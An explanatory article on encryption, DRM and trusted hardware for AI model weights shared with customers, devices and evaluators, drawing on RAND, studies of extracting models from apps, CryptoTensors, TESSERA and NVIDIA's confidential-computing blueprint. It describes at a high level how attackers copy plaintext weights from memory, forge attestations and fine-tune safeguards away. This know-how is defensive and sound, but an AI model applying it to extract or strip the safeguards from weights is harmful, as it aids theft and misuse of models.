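# Encryption and digital rights management for shared AI model weights

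## What is handed over when weights are shared

Encryption and digital rights management for model weights are technical methods that developers use to try to keep control of an AI model after giving someone else a copy. The methods come from older fields, chiefly disk encryption, copy protection for films and software, and secure processors. Developers need them because some customers cannot or will not send their data to the developer's servers, so the developer has to send the model to the customer. The provider is the party that owns the model and sends out its weights, and the recipient is the party that then holds the weights on its premises or device.

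### Weights, and what one copy is worth

A language model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output by a very long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the learned numbers in that arithmetic. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, describes them as the parameters that determine the content of a model's outputs, whose values come from training on numerous examples. Running the model also requires its architecture, the plan of which numbers to combine in which order, which is far less information than the weights. RAND, a US nonprofit research organisation, remarked in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that an engineer could leave a company with the architecture memorised, and that a thief might infer it from the structure of the weights. Anyone who has the weights in readable form, called plaintext weights, therefore has more or less the whole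 product.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits (one byte) each, takes up one terabyte. The same model takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and half a terabyte at 4 bits. An ordinary disk drive can hold any of these versions, and a 10-gigabit-per-second network link can transfer the one-terabyte version in a little over 13 minutes.

RAND considered the size of the weights an advantage for the defender, because terabytes leaving a site are easier to monitor or block than a small file. One of its suggested measures is a hardware limit on all data leaving a protected site, set for example at 5 percent of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that allows 50 gigabytes a year, so a thief would need twenty years to get a full copy out. Compression shortens this time, so *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats the compression ratio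 as one of the factors that decide whether a theft succeeds. These obstacles apply to a thief outside the provider's data centre, but not to a recipient of shared weights, who gets the full copy on delivery.

A single copy of the weights matters so much because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model somebody else has trained at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. Those are 2024 estimates for models of that time. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of graphics processors, concludes that a competitor with a copy can serve the model at negligible marginal cost, and that for many providers the model is the entire product.

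A provider also cannot recall a copy. Even if a platform takes the file down, people who have already downloaded it can pass it on by other means, including peer-to-peer networks that no single party controls. NTIA made this argument about weights that developers publish on purpose, but it also applies to leaks. Much of what makes a model refuse dangerous requests is in the weights, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, warns that an adversary who has them could strip out the safeguards and redistribute an unconstrained version. The usual method is fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on new examples that takes far less skill and computing power than the original training.

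The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. In 2024, RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly. These findings are compatible if "theft" means a break-in and a "leak" can start with someone who had a legitimate copy. Providers that share weights need to plan mainly for leaks.

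### Who receives them

Providers commonly run their models on servers rented from a cloud host and operated by the host's staff. *CloakLM* describes inference, the running of a finished model to answer users, as spread over rented accelerators and shared data centres, with the same weights staying in place through millions of requests. The weights are therefore exposed for months at a time on hardware that belongs to another company.

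An enterprise customer, such as a bank or a hospital group, runs the model in its own data centre to keep its records there. NTIA names health care and finance as industries where this matters, but notes that the developer loses much of its ability to monitor use and misuse. RAND lists "on-premises deployment" among five environments in which weights need protection, and it is the only one that RAND defines by a separate organisation running the model independently.

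Device owners have a smaller model on a phone or laptop, and there may be millions of them. The provider has vetted none of them, and any of them can take the device apart at leisure.

Governments and outside evaluators make up the last group. A government may want to run the model on a network with no outside connection, which also prevents the provider from monitoring it or revoking a key remotely. An evaluator testing a model for dangerous abilities may need to fine-tune it or examine its internals, so being able to send it prompts is not enough. NTIA mentions access for vetted researchers as one of several steps between keeping weights secret and publishing them. Contracts are more effective with these recipients because they are few and the provider knows who they are, but they may also need the deepest access.

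### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the key can read it. Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Encryption at rest protects a stored file, so someone who steals the disk can't read it. Encryption in transit protects the file as it crosses a network. Both are routine, and RAND placed them low on its scale of precautions. Encryption in use, which would protect the data while a processor is working on it, is harder.

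Take a single unit of a neural network with two weights, 0.5 and −2, and let the inputs be 4 and 1. The unit computes 0.5 × 4 + (−2) × 1 = 0. Now suppose that somebody has encrypted the weights with an ordinary cipher, and that the scrambled bytes, read as numbers, happen to come out as 113 and −40. The same arithmetic gives 412, which has no usable relation to the right answer. A language model repeats this operation billions of times for each token, and every error feeds into the next layer. An ordinary processor must therefore decrypt the weights before it can compute anything with them. Decrypting one layer at a time shortens the exposure of each number, but somebody who can read the memory simply collects the layers as they pass. (Cryptographers do have methods for computing on encrypted numbers directly, at a heavy cost in speed.)

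The first two forms of encryption stop protecting the weights when the model starts to run. The plaintext weights are then in the memory of the recipient's machine, where on an ordinary server any administrator with full privileges can copy them. At that point, security depends on who owns the processor and who can read its memory, however strong the cipher was.

### DRM, trusted hardware and the release of keys

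Digital rights management (DRM) uses technology to enforce who may use a file, where, for how long and on what terms. One example is a program that will not open the file after the licence expires. A licence that forbids some use is not DRM by itself, and NTIA notes that behavioural restrictions in AI licences can be hard to enforce. Every DRM scheme needs a component on the recipient's side that blocks forbidden uses, and a recipient who dislikes the terms will attack that component first.

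A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor whose memory the machine's own operator should not be able to read or alter. Some designs encrypt whatever the chip writes out to memory, while others block outside requests to read it. The weights are still plaintext where the arithmetic happens, but the administrator and the operating system they control should see nothing useful. Confidential computing means running a workload inside a TEE, and this is what "encryption in use" refers to in most commercial talk.

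A remote provider still has to verify that the secure environment is genuine. It does this through attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what it is and what software it has loaded. The statement includes a measurement of the software, a cryptographic hash that changes if anyone changes the software. The provider checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates and compares the measurement with the one it expects. The provider must therefore trust the chip maker, which it can accept more easily than trusting the recipient.

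The key broker is the service that carries out this check against a policy and then releases or refuses the decryption key. The provider can later revoke a recipient's permission, so that the broker releases no further keys to that recipient. Revocation stops the model from starting again, but it has no effect on plaintext weights that somebody has already copied out.

### The DVD precedent

The film industry made a similar bargain with its customers in the 1990s, when it sold DVDs encrypted with the Content Scramble System (CSS) and licensed manufacturers to build players that contained the keys. *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System* (Stevenson, 1999) describes how the keys worked. Each disc carried 409 copies of its own disc key, each encrypted under a different player key. A player with the key for slot 213, for example, decrypted the 213th copy and checked the result against a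 hash on the disc. It then used the disc key to decrypt the title key, and the title key to decrypt the film.

In September 1999, a fifteen-year-old Norwegian, Jon Johansen, and two other people reverse-engineered a licensed DVD player and obtained the algorithm and keys, according to The IT Law Wiki's account of the later court case. Patrizio (1999), in *Why the DVD Hack Was a Cinch*, reported that one licensee had neglected to encrypt its decryption key. The cipher was also weak. Its 40-bit key allowed about a trillion possibilities, which was already too few, and Stevenson found a shortcut that needed only about 2²⁵ (34 million) steps. A home computer of the day could recover a disc key in under 18 seconds without any player key. The designers had provided a way to revoke a compromised player by leaving its copy of the disc key off new discs, but this achieved little because an attacker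 with one working player key could derive others.

Although better engineering would have prevented all of that, the cryptographer Schneier (1999) argued in *DVD Encryption Broken* that it would not have saved the system. To show a film, a software player has to put the decryption key and the decrypted film in the computer's memory, where whoever controls the computer can take either one. One capable person can then write a program that does this for everybody else. Schneier allowed one exception, which is that the attack fails if decryption and viewing both happen inside tamperproof hardware. He did not expect this to help much, because he thought tamperproof hardware was "largely a myth".

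Schneier's argument applies fully to weights on an ordinary processor. Secure hardware protects models somewhat better than films. A film has to be displayed to be watched, and a camera can record the screen, whereas weights can stay inside the hardware because the customer needs only the model's answers. A rival can train another model on those answers, which is called distillation, but this takes further work and produces only an imitation. A provider with forty corporate customers can also encrypt each customer's file under a different key, which DVD makers could not do for discs sold in shops. Both advantages are lost if anyone extracts the weights from one customer's hardware, because the decrypted weights run anywhere. Protection therefore depends on whether the hardware resists extraction better than Schneier expected.

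### RAND's recommendations

Policy advice on weights mostly follows Schneier's exception, and it usually starts from RAND's 2024 report. RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five security levels, from a system that stops amateurs (level 1) to one that might stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states (level 5). It judged level 5 unattainable at the time. Its urgent priorities for AI companies included keeping all copies on a limited number of monitored systems, reducing the number of people with access, hardening the interfaces to the weights, running programmes against insider threats, and adopting confidential computing.

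A provider that ships its weights gives up the first two of these, because each recipient adds another site that holds the weights and another set of staff with access to them. Confidential computing is the item on the list that can still work on the recipient's hardware, and RAND attached conditions to it. The environment must resist physical attack. The key that encrypts the weights must be generated inside the environment and stay there. Only audited, signed code may run, and it may output only the model's response. The condition about the key suits a company guarding its own servers better than one sharing its weights, since a provider that sends out an encrypted file normally has the key first and must get it safely into the recipient's hardware.

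In mid-2024, RAND reported overwhelming agreement among its experts that confidential computing is important. The same report said that the technology for graphics processors was nascent and not ready for production, and that it offered no protection against physical attacks. The hardware has advanced since then, but two years later *AI Security Priorities* still held that some settings, including highly sensitive national security work, need more than a trusted execution environment (TEE) provides.

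RAND's current practical advice takes the form of a questionnaire. *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), published in February, covers AI systems of every type and returns a list of controls tailored to the user's answers. Its table of controls for model weights lists encryption at rest and in transit, access by role, hashes and digital signatures to detect tampering, and guards and badges at the door. It has no entry for confidential computing. One entry recommends that developers store weights on secure servers and not on local devices, which is sound advice for a company's own copies, but a provider of on-device models cannot follow it.

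### Four adversaries and four aims

RAND's 2024 report sorts attackers by resources and lists 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories. For shared weights, it is more useful to sort attackers by how much access they have before doing anything wrong. A recipient who owns the building does not need many of the physical-access methods RAND lists, such as armed break-in and evading door controls.

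An outsider has no legitimate access and must break in over a network or by using someone else's credentials. A malicious administrator has full control of the software on the recipient's machines but does not touch the hardware. An owner with physical access can open the case, attach instruments and take as long as necessary. An authorised user who misuses the model comes last because the provider has already approved their access. The hardware is genuine, the attestation is correct and the broker has properly released the key, and the harm lies in what the user does with the working model.

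The provider may want to stop anyone from copying the weights, running them without permission, altering them, or using them for a forbidden purpose. A measure that achieves one of these aims may not achieve the others. A digital signature can reveal an alteration but doesn't prevent copying, and a paying customer can still use a copy-proof model to write malware. The table gives an example of how each adversary might defeat each aim.

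| | No copying | No unauthorised running | No alteration | No forbidden purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Steals the file from a server | Runs the model through a stolen account | Swaps in a doctored file during delivery | Uses stolen access for an attack |
| Malicious administrator | Copies plaintext weights from memory | Starts extra copies, or keeps one going after the licence ends | Fine-tunes the safeguards away | Switches off filters and logs |
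| Owner with physical access | Reads memory or chip connections with instruments | Fakes the attestation with a key taken from a chip | Tampers with memory or firmware | Runs the model where nobody can observe it |
| Authorised user who misuses the model | Distils the model from its answers | Lends the account to others | Abuses a permitted fine-tuning service | Asks for forbidden work |

Ordinary encryption, at rest and in transit, mainly addresses the top row. TEEs were designed for the second row, and how far they also protect against the third is disputed and still being tested. In the bottom row, the cryptography has worked as intended, but it provides no way to distinguish permitted questions from forbidden ones.

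The adversaries are defined by role, so one party can be several of them. A company that runs a model on its own premises owns the hardware, employs the administrators and writes the prompts, though it may at least have a contract to lose and a security department that keeps those jobs separate. On a phone, the same person is usually the owner, administrator and user.

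## Encrypted model files on devices the user owns

The simplest way to protect a model on a user's phone is to encrypt the model file before shipping it and have the app decrypt it on the device. This requires no special hardware, and many app developers were doing it by 2020.

### From packaging to loading

Providers usually protect a large file with two keys. They generate a random content key and encrypt the weights with it. They then encrypt, or "wrap", the content key with a master key and ship the wrapped key and the encrypted weights together. Software on the device unwraps the content key, decrypts the weights and passes them to the program that runs the model.

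A content key is only 16 or 32 bytes long. A provider with forty customers can therefore wrap one content key under forty master keys, which is much quicker than encrypting a terabyte of weights forty times. But all forty packages then share a content key, so a customer who extracts it can decrypt the other thirty-nine.

A guide from OpenVINO, Intel's toolkit for running trained models, shows the simplest version of the method, with one key instead of two. OpenVINO does no encryption itself, so the developer adds a third-party tool such as OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. To load the model, the developer's program takes a password from the user and decrypts two files, one with the model's structure and one with its weights, into temporary memory. It then passes the decrypted model to OpenVINO, which can't load an encrypted one.

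A November 2023 OpenVINO blog post showed how to encrypt a model with AES, the standard cipher, and warned that this protects the model only on disk. To protect it in memory, the post recommended Intel's SGX, a TEE, and the OpenVINO Security Add-on, which runs the model in an isolated virtual machine and checks the user's licence. Intel no longer accepts patches to the Add-on, according to OpenVINO's current description of it.

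When the model loads, the device's memory contains the key and the complete plaintext weights. In the guide's example, the user also knows the password and could decrypt the same two files on any other computer.

### Keeping the key on the device

The provider wants to keep the decryption key secret from the phone's owner, so the app can't ask the owner to type it in, and the developer has to deliver it some other way. If the key is in the app's code, everyone who downloads the app has both the encrypted file and the key, and only has to find the key. A server can instead send the key after checking a licence. This keeps the key out of the download and lets the provider stop sending it, but once the key arrives, it is in the device's memory like any other data.

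It is better to store the decryption key in hardware. Many processors have a protected area that can store and use a key without exposing it to the operating system. OpenVINO's guide suggests SGX for this because it can also bind the decryption secrets to one device, so that a copy of the encrypted file can't be opened on another.

Keeping the decryption key in a protected area of the device does not necessarily protect the weights. If the protected area decrypts the file and writes the weights to ordinary memory, an attacker who controls the operating system can read them there without the key. The key is still worth protecting, because a thief who has it can decrypt every copy of the file encrypted under it, including copies obtained later.

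Some providers also avoid leaving a readable file in storage. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) describes how Apple lets developers encrypt models in its compiled Core ML format and deliver them to an iPhone either inside the app or from Apple's servers when the app first starts. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025), a study of a Google component that runs an AI model on Android phones, concluded that neither encryption nor late downloading stops a person with privileged access to the running device, who can capture the model while it loads. The researchers didn't need to capture SafetyCore's model this way because they recovered it from storage.

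### The CryptoTensors format

OpenVINO's example encrypts the whole model as one block, which suits small models better than large ones. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes an encrypted format for large language models that extends Safetensors, a format many developers use to publish model weights. Existing software needs little change to load it.

A Safetensors file has a header that lists the name, shape and position of every tensor (a block of weights, such as one matrix in one layer), followed by a body that contains the weights themselves. A program can read the header first and then fetch only the tensors it needs. Encrypting the whole file would prevent this, so CryptoTensors leaves the header readable and encrypts each tensor in the body separately. As a result, anyone with the file can read the tensors' names and shapes, which reveal much of the model's architecture.

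The format adds four fields to the header. The first gives the loading software the location of the keys, which may be a local file, a web address or a key broker. The second holds the wrapped content key for each encrypted tensor, along with a short tag used to detect changes to the encrypted numbers. The third contains the access policy, written in the policy language Rego. The fourth is a digital signature over the header, which prevents anyone from changing the policy without detection.

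Each tensor has its own random content key, and a single master key encrypts all the content keys. Qwen3-32B, the largest model that Zhu and colleagues tested, has 707 tensors and therefore 707 content keys, which add about 178 kilobytes to a model of some 60 gigabytes.

When somebody opens the file, the loader checks the signature and then the local part of the policy, which might require a particular device. If a broker holds the master key, the loader sends it the header and a report on the device. The broker checks the signature and the remote part of the policy before it returns the key.

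Only the remote part of the scheme does much to stop a hostile owner. The loader runs on the owner's machine, so the owner can replace it with a version that skips the local check. The owner can't tamper with the broker, but the broker loses control once it sends the master key, unless the key goes into hardware that the owner can't read, as in NVIDIA's design for running a provider's model on a customer's servers. Revocation doesn't disable a master key that a customer has already saved, and that key will decrypt any copy of the same file.

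Encryption makes loading much slower. The table gives load times in seconds for vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers, two common programs that run language models, with ratios calculated from Zhu and colleagues' published timings.

| Model | vLLM, ordinary file | vLLM, encrypted file | Ratio | Transformers, ordinary file | Transformers, encrypted file | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.3 | 2.1 | 6 | 1.2 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
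| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 | 27.1 | 16 | 4.6 | 25.6 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 3.1 | 61.9 | 20 | 9.6 | 50.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6 | 111.9 | 15 | 21.2 | 107.7 | 5.1 |

Zhu and colleagues report an average slowdown of about eightfold in vLLM, though most of their own timings imply a larger one. Even so, a two-minute wait is tolerable for a server that then runs for weeks. Most of the wait is also avoidable, because when they profiled one tensor of about 300 megabytes, decryption took only 13.5 percent of the loading time, and the program spent nearly all the rest copying data within memory.

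Once the model is loaded, encryption has almost no effect on its speed. The 32-billion-parameter model produced 42.9 tokens per second from the encrypted file and 43.1 from the ordinary one. The speeds are so close because the library decrypts each tensor once and then keeps the plaintext in memory. The library makes a second plaintext copy when it passes the tensor to Python, so memory briefly holds two plaintext copies as well as the encrypted one.

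The paper's threat model is consistent with this design. It assumes an attacker who has the whole file and any tools they like, but none of the keys. It also assumes a trustworthy key broker, and treats protecting the broker and distributing keys as out of scope. Under those assumptions the cipher is fully adequate. But a paying customer necessarily has the key, and a malicious administrator can read the memory into which the library decrypts the weights, so the threat model excludes the people a provider of shared weights has most reason to worry about. Zhu and colleagues leave connecting the format to a real broker for future work.

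They also suggest encrypting only some of the tensors to save time. Encrypting a random tenth of the tensors in Qwen3-8B added about 5 percent to the time needed to save the file. Partial encryption seems reasonable if the provider has fine-tuned a public model and encrypts everything it changed. It is riskier for a wholly proprietary model, because the experiment measured time and memory but did not test what an attacker could do with the unencrypted nine tenths.

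### Evidence from phone apps

The best-known measurement of model encryption on consumer devices is *Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020), published at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. The researchers collected 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores, and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone, mainly for tasks such as recognising faces and reading identity cards. They judged whether a model was encrypted by measuring how random its file looked, since good encryption produces bytes that are almost indistinguishable from noise.

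In 602 of the 1,468 apps, or 41 percent, the models were unencrypted, and anyone could take them by downloading and unpacking the app. Only 26 percent of the machine-learning apps on Google Play protected their models, compared with 66 percent on 360 Mobile Assistant, a Chinese store.

The researchers then selected 82 apps that seemed to have encrypted models and ran them on phones they controlled, looking for the decrypted model in memory. They got the machine-learning feature to run in 29 of these and recovered the model from 18. The paper gives this as 66 percent, although 18 out of 29 is 62 percent. In many of the other apps, they could not run the feature for reasons unrelated to cryptography, such as needing a local bank account to turn it on. Sun and colleagues, who budgeted two hours for each app, attributed the 11 failures among the 29 apps to the limits of their deliberately simple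 tool.

Many apps had bought the same encrypted model from the same supplier, so the damage extended well beyond 18 apps. Of the 866 apps with protected models, the researchers counted 347 that used one of the recovered models with the same protection. One model, which checks that a live person is in front of the camera, was in 81 apps. Such a supplier depends on the security of its customers' least secure app, and so does a bank that licenses the model.

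Extra layers of encryption did not protect the models in two apps. One, a loan app, encrypted each model, packed the results into an archive and encrypted the archive again. The other also encrypted its decryption code. The researchers recovered plaintext models from both, because each app had to undo all its layers before it could use the model. For 12 of the 15 recovered models listed in the paper, the plaintext was still in memory when the app was about to discard it, so an attacker did not need precise timing to copy it.

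Licence checks were weak too. Suppliers' software typically checked a licence before decrypting the model, but app developers shipped the licence file unprotected inside the app. Sun and colleagues found 60 cases in which different companies' apps used the same licence, including one licence used in the apps of 12 companies, and they suspected illegal use. One supplier charged $50,000 to $200,000 a year for a licence that worked offline, but it could not see how many devices were using the model under such a licence. A licence that required each device to register online let the supplier count devices, but registration needed a connection.

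These figures are old and cover small models, the largest about 20 megabytes. Later work mostly points the same way. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes a study that examined more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted 16,500 models. However, methods that read memory or measure indirect signals worked on a test bench but often failed on real apps, because the researchers could not reproduce the right conditions. Encryption therefore seems to offer some protection against bulk extraction, but much less against somebody who wants one particular model and is willing to spend a day on it.

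An attacker may be able to use a model without obtaining its weights in a usable file. *DEMISTIFY*, a paper on reusing stolen models, describes a tool that automatically runs the relevant parts of an app so that the attacker can use its model. The app itself decrypts the model. According to the review, the tool succeeded with 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps, or 83 percent, and helped to get around licence checks. For a provider worried about unlicensed use rather than copying, this is nearly as bad as losing the file.

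### Decryption inside the accelerator

Language models on phones have the same weakness. *TZ-LLM* (2025), which proposes running them inside TrustZone, the TEE in Arm processors, points out that apps that only encrypt the file still expose the parameters in memory. But moving the whole model into a TEE is awkward on a small device. Sun and colleagues noted that 54 percent of the machine-learning apps they studied used the phone's graphics processor, which a TEE could not easily reach. A TEE may also need memory permanently reserved for it, and reserving 2 gigabytes takes up a quarter of the memory on an 8-gigabyte phone.

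*TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) proposes a different arrangement, but first demonstrates the problem. Naskar loaded two small image classifiers and a small language model onto a Jetson AGX Xavier, an NVIDIA computer for robots and similar equipment, in which the main processor and the AI accelerator share memory. Naskar then used ordinary administrator rights to read the models' weights from that memory, without exploiting a software flaw. The copies matched the originals byte for byte.

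The test used models from ordinary files, so it did not break any encryption. It is still relevant to encrypted files, because software that decrypts a model into shared memory before running it leaves the weights exposed in the same way. The test required only the access that a malicious administrator already has, without instruments or physical tampering.

Naskar proposes keeping the weights encrypted in shared memory and decrypting them on their way into the accelerator. A small circuit on the chip would fetch 64 bytes at a time, decrypt them and write them to accelerator memory that the main processor cannot read. The chip would erase the plaintext before switching to another task.

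The model's key would reach the decryption circuit without passing through ordinary memory. The manufacturer gives each device a private key, fixed permanently in the chip, and publishes the matching public key. The provider packages the model's key with a hash of the approved app's signing certificate and encrypts the package to that public key. A protected part of the chip decrypts the package, checks that the request comes from the approved app, and sends the model's key directly to the decryption circuit. Only the approved app on that device can use the package.

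The circuit uses a form of AES that turns the key and a counter into a stream of random-looking bits, the keystream. It combines plaintext and keystream with the XOR operation, written ⊕, which gives 1 wherever two bits differ:

encrypted data = weights ⊕ keystream

Applying the same keystream again restores the weights. The counter must change from one piece to the next. If every 64-byte piece used the same keystream, encrypting a piece whose weights were all zero would produce the keystream itself (0 ⊕ keystream = keystream), and an attacker who spotted it could decrypt the whole model. Long runs of zeros are common in some neural networks. Naskar therefore derives the counter from each piece's physical address.

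This also makes the scheme fast, because the circuit receives the address before the data and can prepare the keystream in the meantime. Naskar measured the timing on the Jetson, using AES software on the main processor in place of the future circuit. Preparing 64 bytes of keystream took 16.8 nanoseconds and a read from memory took 43.2, so only the XOR would remain once the data arrived.

The paper's only measured results are the extraction and those timings, along with similar timings on two other machines. Nobody has yet made the chip. The headline figure, that Tessera would sustain 98.4 percent of the memory's maximum bandwidth, comes from a model that Naskar describes as an idealised upper bound. The estimates of silicon area (0.04 square millimetres) and power (about 90 milliwatts) are projected from published figures for other chips.

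The design hides the weights but does not detect changes to them, so an attacker who can write to memory could flip chosen bits of the model. Naskar ranks this as the most urgent thing to fix. The threat model excludes attackers who open the chip, disturb its operation or measure its power use. The keystream depends on the physical address where the device stores each piece of the model, which a provider normally can't know when it encrypts the file. For weights that come from a provider, either the device must put the model at addresses fixed in advance, or trusted hardware must encrypt it again on arrival.

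### Adversaries that encryption stops or delays

File encryption protects a model if an outsider steals the file from a download server, a backup or a lost disk, as long as the key is stored elsewhere. An app that contains its own key doesn't meet this condition. Encryption can also reveal that a file has been altered if the format includes a check for changes, as CryptoTensors does for the tensors it encrypts. OpenVINO's basic example has no such check, and its guide leaves authentication to the developer. Encryption doesn't stop an outsider who takes over a legitimate user's account, because the software will decrypt the model for them as it would for the user.

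Encryption only delays a malicious administrator, and evidence from phone apps suggests the delay is often a matter of hours. The owner of the device has the same powers and can usually copy the weights without opening the case. How much a delay is worth depends on the model. A supplier of many cheap models that it replaces every few months may be content if a thief needs an afternoon to copy each one. Delay is less useful for a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train, because a single patient thief can still copy it. A circuit like Naskar's could protect the weights better against administrators, and to some extent against owners, but providers can't buy one. In the meantime, some researchers have tried scrambling the weights themselves, so that a plaintext copy from memory is of little use without a further secret.

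File encryption does not even delay an authorised user who misuses the model.

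## NVIDIA's design for running a provider's model on a customer's servers

File encryption no longer protects a model's weights once they are decrypted into memory that the machine's owner can read. For servers, unlike phones, a provider can already buy main processors and graphics processors (GPUs) that are meant to stop the owner from reading that memory. NVIDIA, which makes the GPUs, has published a reference architecture (a blueprint for other companies to build from) for using this hardware to run a provider's model in a customer's data centre. The document, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, was last updated in June 2026. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, Dell and SpaceXAI already use the underlying technology to protect weights on customers' premises.

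NVIDIA's *Introduction* to the blueprint compares three ways of supplying a model. Customers can send their data to the provider's servers, which keeps the weights safe but means the data leaves the customer's own systems. If the provider releases open weights instead, customers can keep their data in-house, but the provider loses control of the weights. The blueprint, which runs the provider's model on the customer's servers, is meant to protect both the data and the weights.

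NVIDIA's design runs the provider's model in a confidential virtual machine. A virtual machine is a software imitation of a whole computer, and the program that runs it, the hypervisor, can normally read all its memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the main processor encrypts that memory so the hypervisor can't read it. Intel calls its version TDX, and AMD calls its version SEV-SNP. NVIDIA's *Scope* limits the blueprint to inference, so a customer who wants to fine-tune the model on its own records needs another arrangement.

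### What each party controls

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* divides the work among several parties and states what each must not be able to access. The table lists the main parties.

| Party | Controls | Must not get |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Weights, contents of the virtual machine, rules for releasing the key | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
| Customer's data owner | Who may use the model, what data goes in, what the system logs | Plaintext weights, keys, model internals |
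| Platform operator | Host machine, firmware, network, storage, launch of the virtual machine | Plaintext weights, keys, memory of the running virtual machine |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | Attestation client, measurement tools, patches | Keys, unless it also runs the key service |
| Key-release authority | List of approved measurements, release policy, key service | Administration of the host or virtual machine, by default |

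On a customer's premises, the data owner and the platform operator are often the same company. That company has a copy of the encrypted weights and full control of the machines, so the scheme has to protect the weights from it. The provider must still rely on the operator to keep the service running, because the operator can always cut the power or block the network.

### The protocol, and who could cheat

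The provider first builds a disk image for the virtual machine. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* calls for an image that contains only what inference and attestation need, with remote login disabled. The provider encrypts the weights, signs the image and writes the policy for releasing the key. It then loads the key and the policy into a key service and delivers the image and the encrypted weights.

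The customer can copy the encrypted file at this point. The copy is useless without the key, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper on design principles by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, warns that a thief may store encrypted weights until the key leaks or somebody breaks the cipher. The provider could also cheat by building an image that sends the customer's prompts somewhere else. The customer's network rules limit where the virtual machine can connect, but NVIDIA does not claim to protect a customer against a malicious image.

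The platform operator then configures the hardware and launches the virtual machine. A dishonest operator could launch a doctored image with remote login enabled, or leave the GPU's confidential mode off. The design doesn't stop such a machine from starting, but it relies on the measurement to reveal the change, so the machine should never receive the key. The measurement changes if anyone alters the bootloader, the operating system's kernel, the drivers, the inference server or any setting the policy covers.

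To get the key, the virtual machine has to prove its state to a verifier. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has the verifier send a nonce, a number it uses only once. A program inside the virtual machine collects signed evidence from the main processor and the GPU, and the evidence includes the nonce. An operator who recorded the evidence from an honest launch therefore can't replay it later. Inventing evidence should fail as well, because each GPU signs with a private key that NVIDIA fuses into the chip during manufacture and never exposes to software. (An attacker who extracts such a key from a chip can forge attestations.)

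An operator might also pair a genuine confidential virtual machine with an unprotected GPU, or pass along evidence from a genuine GPU in another machine. Checking the GPU alone is not enough to rule this out. Intel explains that a protected GPU relies on the main processor's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and to manage the data passing between the two. *TDX+C-GPU EAR profile* (Kostal et al., 2026), a draft standard for Microsoft's Azure cloud, goes further, calling for cryptographic proof that the processor, virtual machine and GPUs belong together before anyone releases a secret to them.

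The verifier compares the evidence with a list of approved values. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or measurements, disabled security features and revoked certificates. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes a service that supplies signed reference values for the company's GPUs. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* requires somebody to register the virtual machine image's hash before the key service releases a production key.

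Whoever maintains this list can cheat by adding the hash of a doctored image. In the virtual-machine blueprint, the key-release authority controls the list. NVIDIA also has a blueprint for customers who use Kubernetes, a system that schedules and runs programs packaged in containers. In that version, according to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for containers, the platform operator and the software supplier register the reference values. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* gives the same two parties control of the key broker's configuration. This seems a real weakness where the operator is the customer, because the party under suspicion then helps decide what counts as approved. A provider using that version would want to check the reference values itself.

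The provider also has to trust NVIDIA a great deal, because NVIDIA makes the GPU, puts the signing key in it, publishes the reference values and runs the service that normally verifies the evidence.

Once the evidence passes, the key broker confirms the requester's identity and sends the model's key. The operator controls the network and could record this message. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a defense in which the protected environment generates a temporary key pair and puts the public key in its signed attestation. The broker encrypts the model's key to that public key, so only the environment that produced the attestation can decrypt it.

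The virtual machine then decrypts the weights, passes them to the GPU over an encrypted link and starts accepting requests. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* requires every component that can access plaintext weights, prompts or intermediate results to be inside the attested boundary. The virtual machine must keep any readable temporary files in its own protected storage, and it deletes them when it shuts down.

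Attestation normally happens only once, at startup. Kostal et al. point out that the result describes the system at that moment and stays valid only if the system doesn't change, so the platform has to block changes such as connecting another GPU to a running machine. A provider that wants to revoke permission for a model that is already running needs another mechanism, such as licence conditions that the software keeps checking.

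### Where the key broker should run

In NVIDIA's design, the provider uploads its keys to a key service on the customer's premises. The system can then work without a constant connection to the provider, but the keys are in the same building as the encrypted weights.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the service. The most convenient is the key service of the cloud company that hosts the model, which often has built-in support for checking attestations. But the cloud company has physical and technical access to that service, and it is one of the parties the provider wanted to avoid trusting. Using the provider's own server avoids this problem, but the provider then has to secure the connection, protect the keys and write code that checks attestations correctly. The paper considers each of these tasks hard enough that the provider could get it wrong.

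The service could also run inside the TEE, so the key is created there and never leaves. This would meet the condition in RAND's 2024 report that a TEE should generate and hold the key itself. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read that condition as effectively mandatory at RAND's two highest security levels. This design is awkward to build because some TEEs have no permanent storage. On those, the service would have to stay on all the time and keep its keys in encrypted memory.

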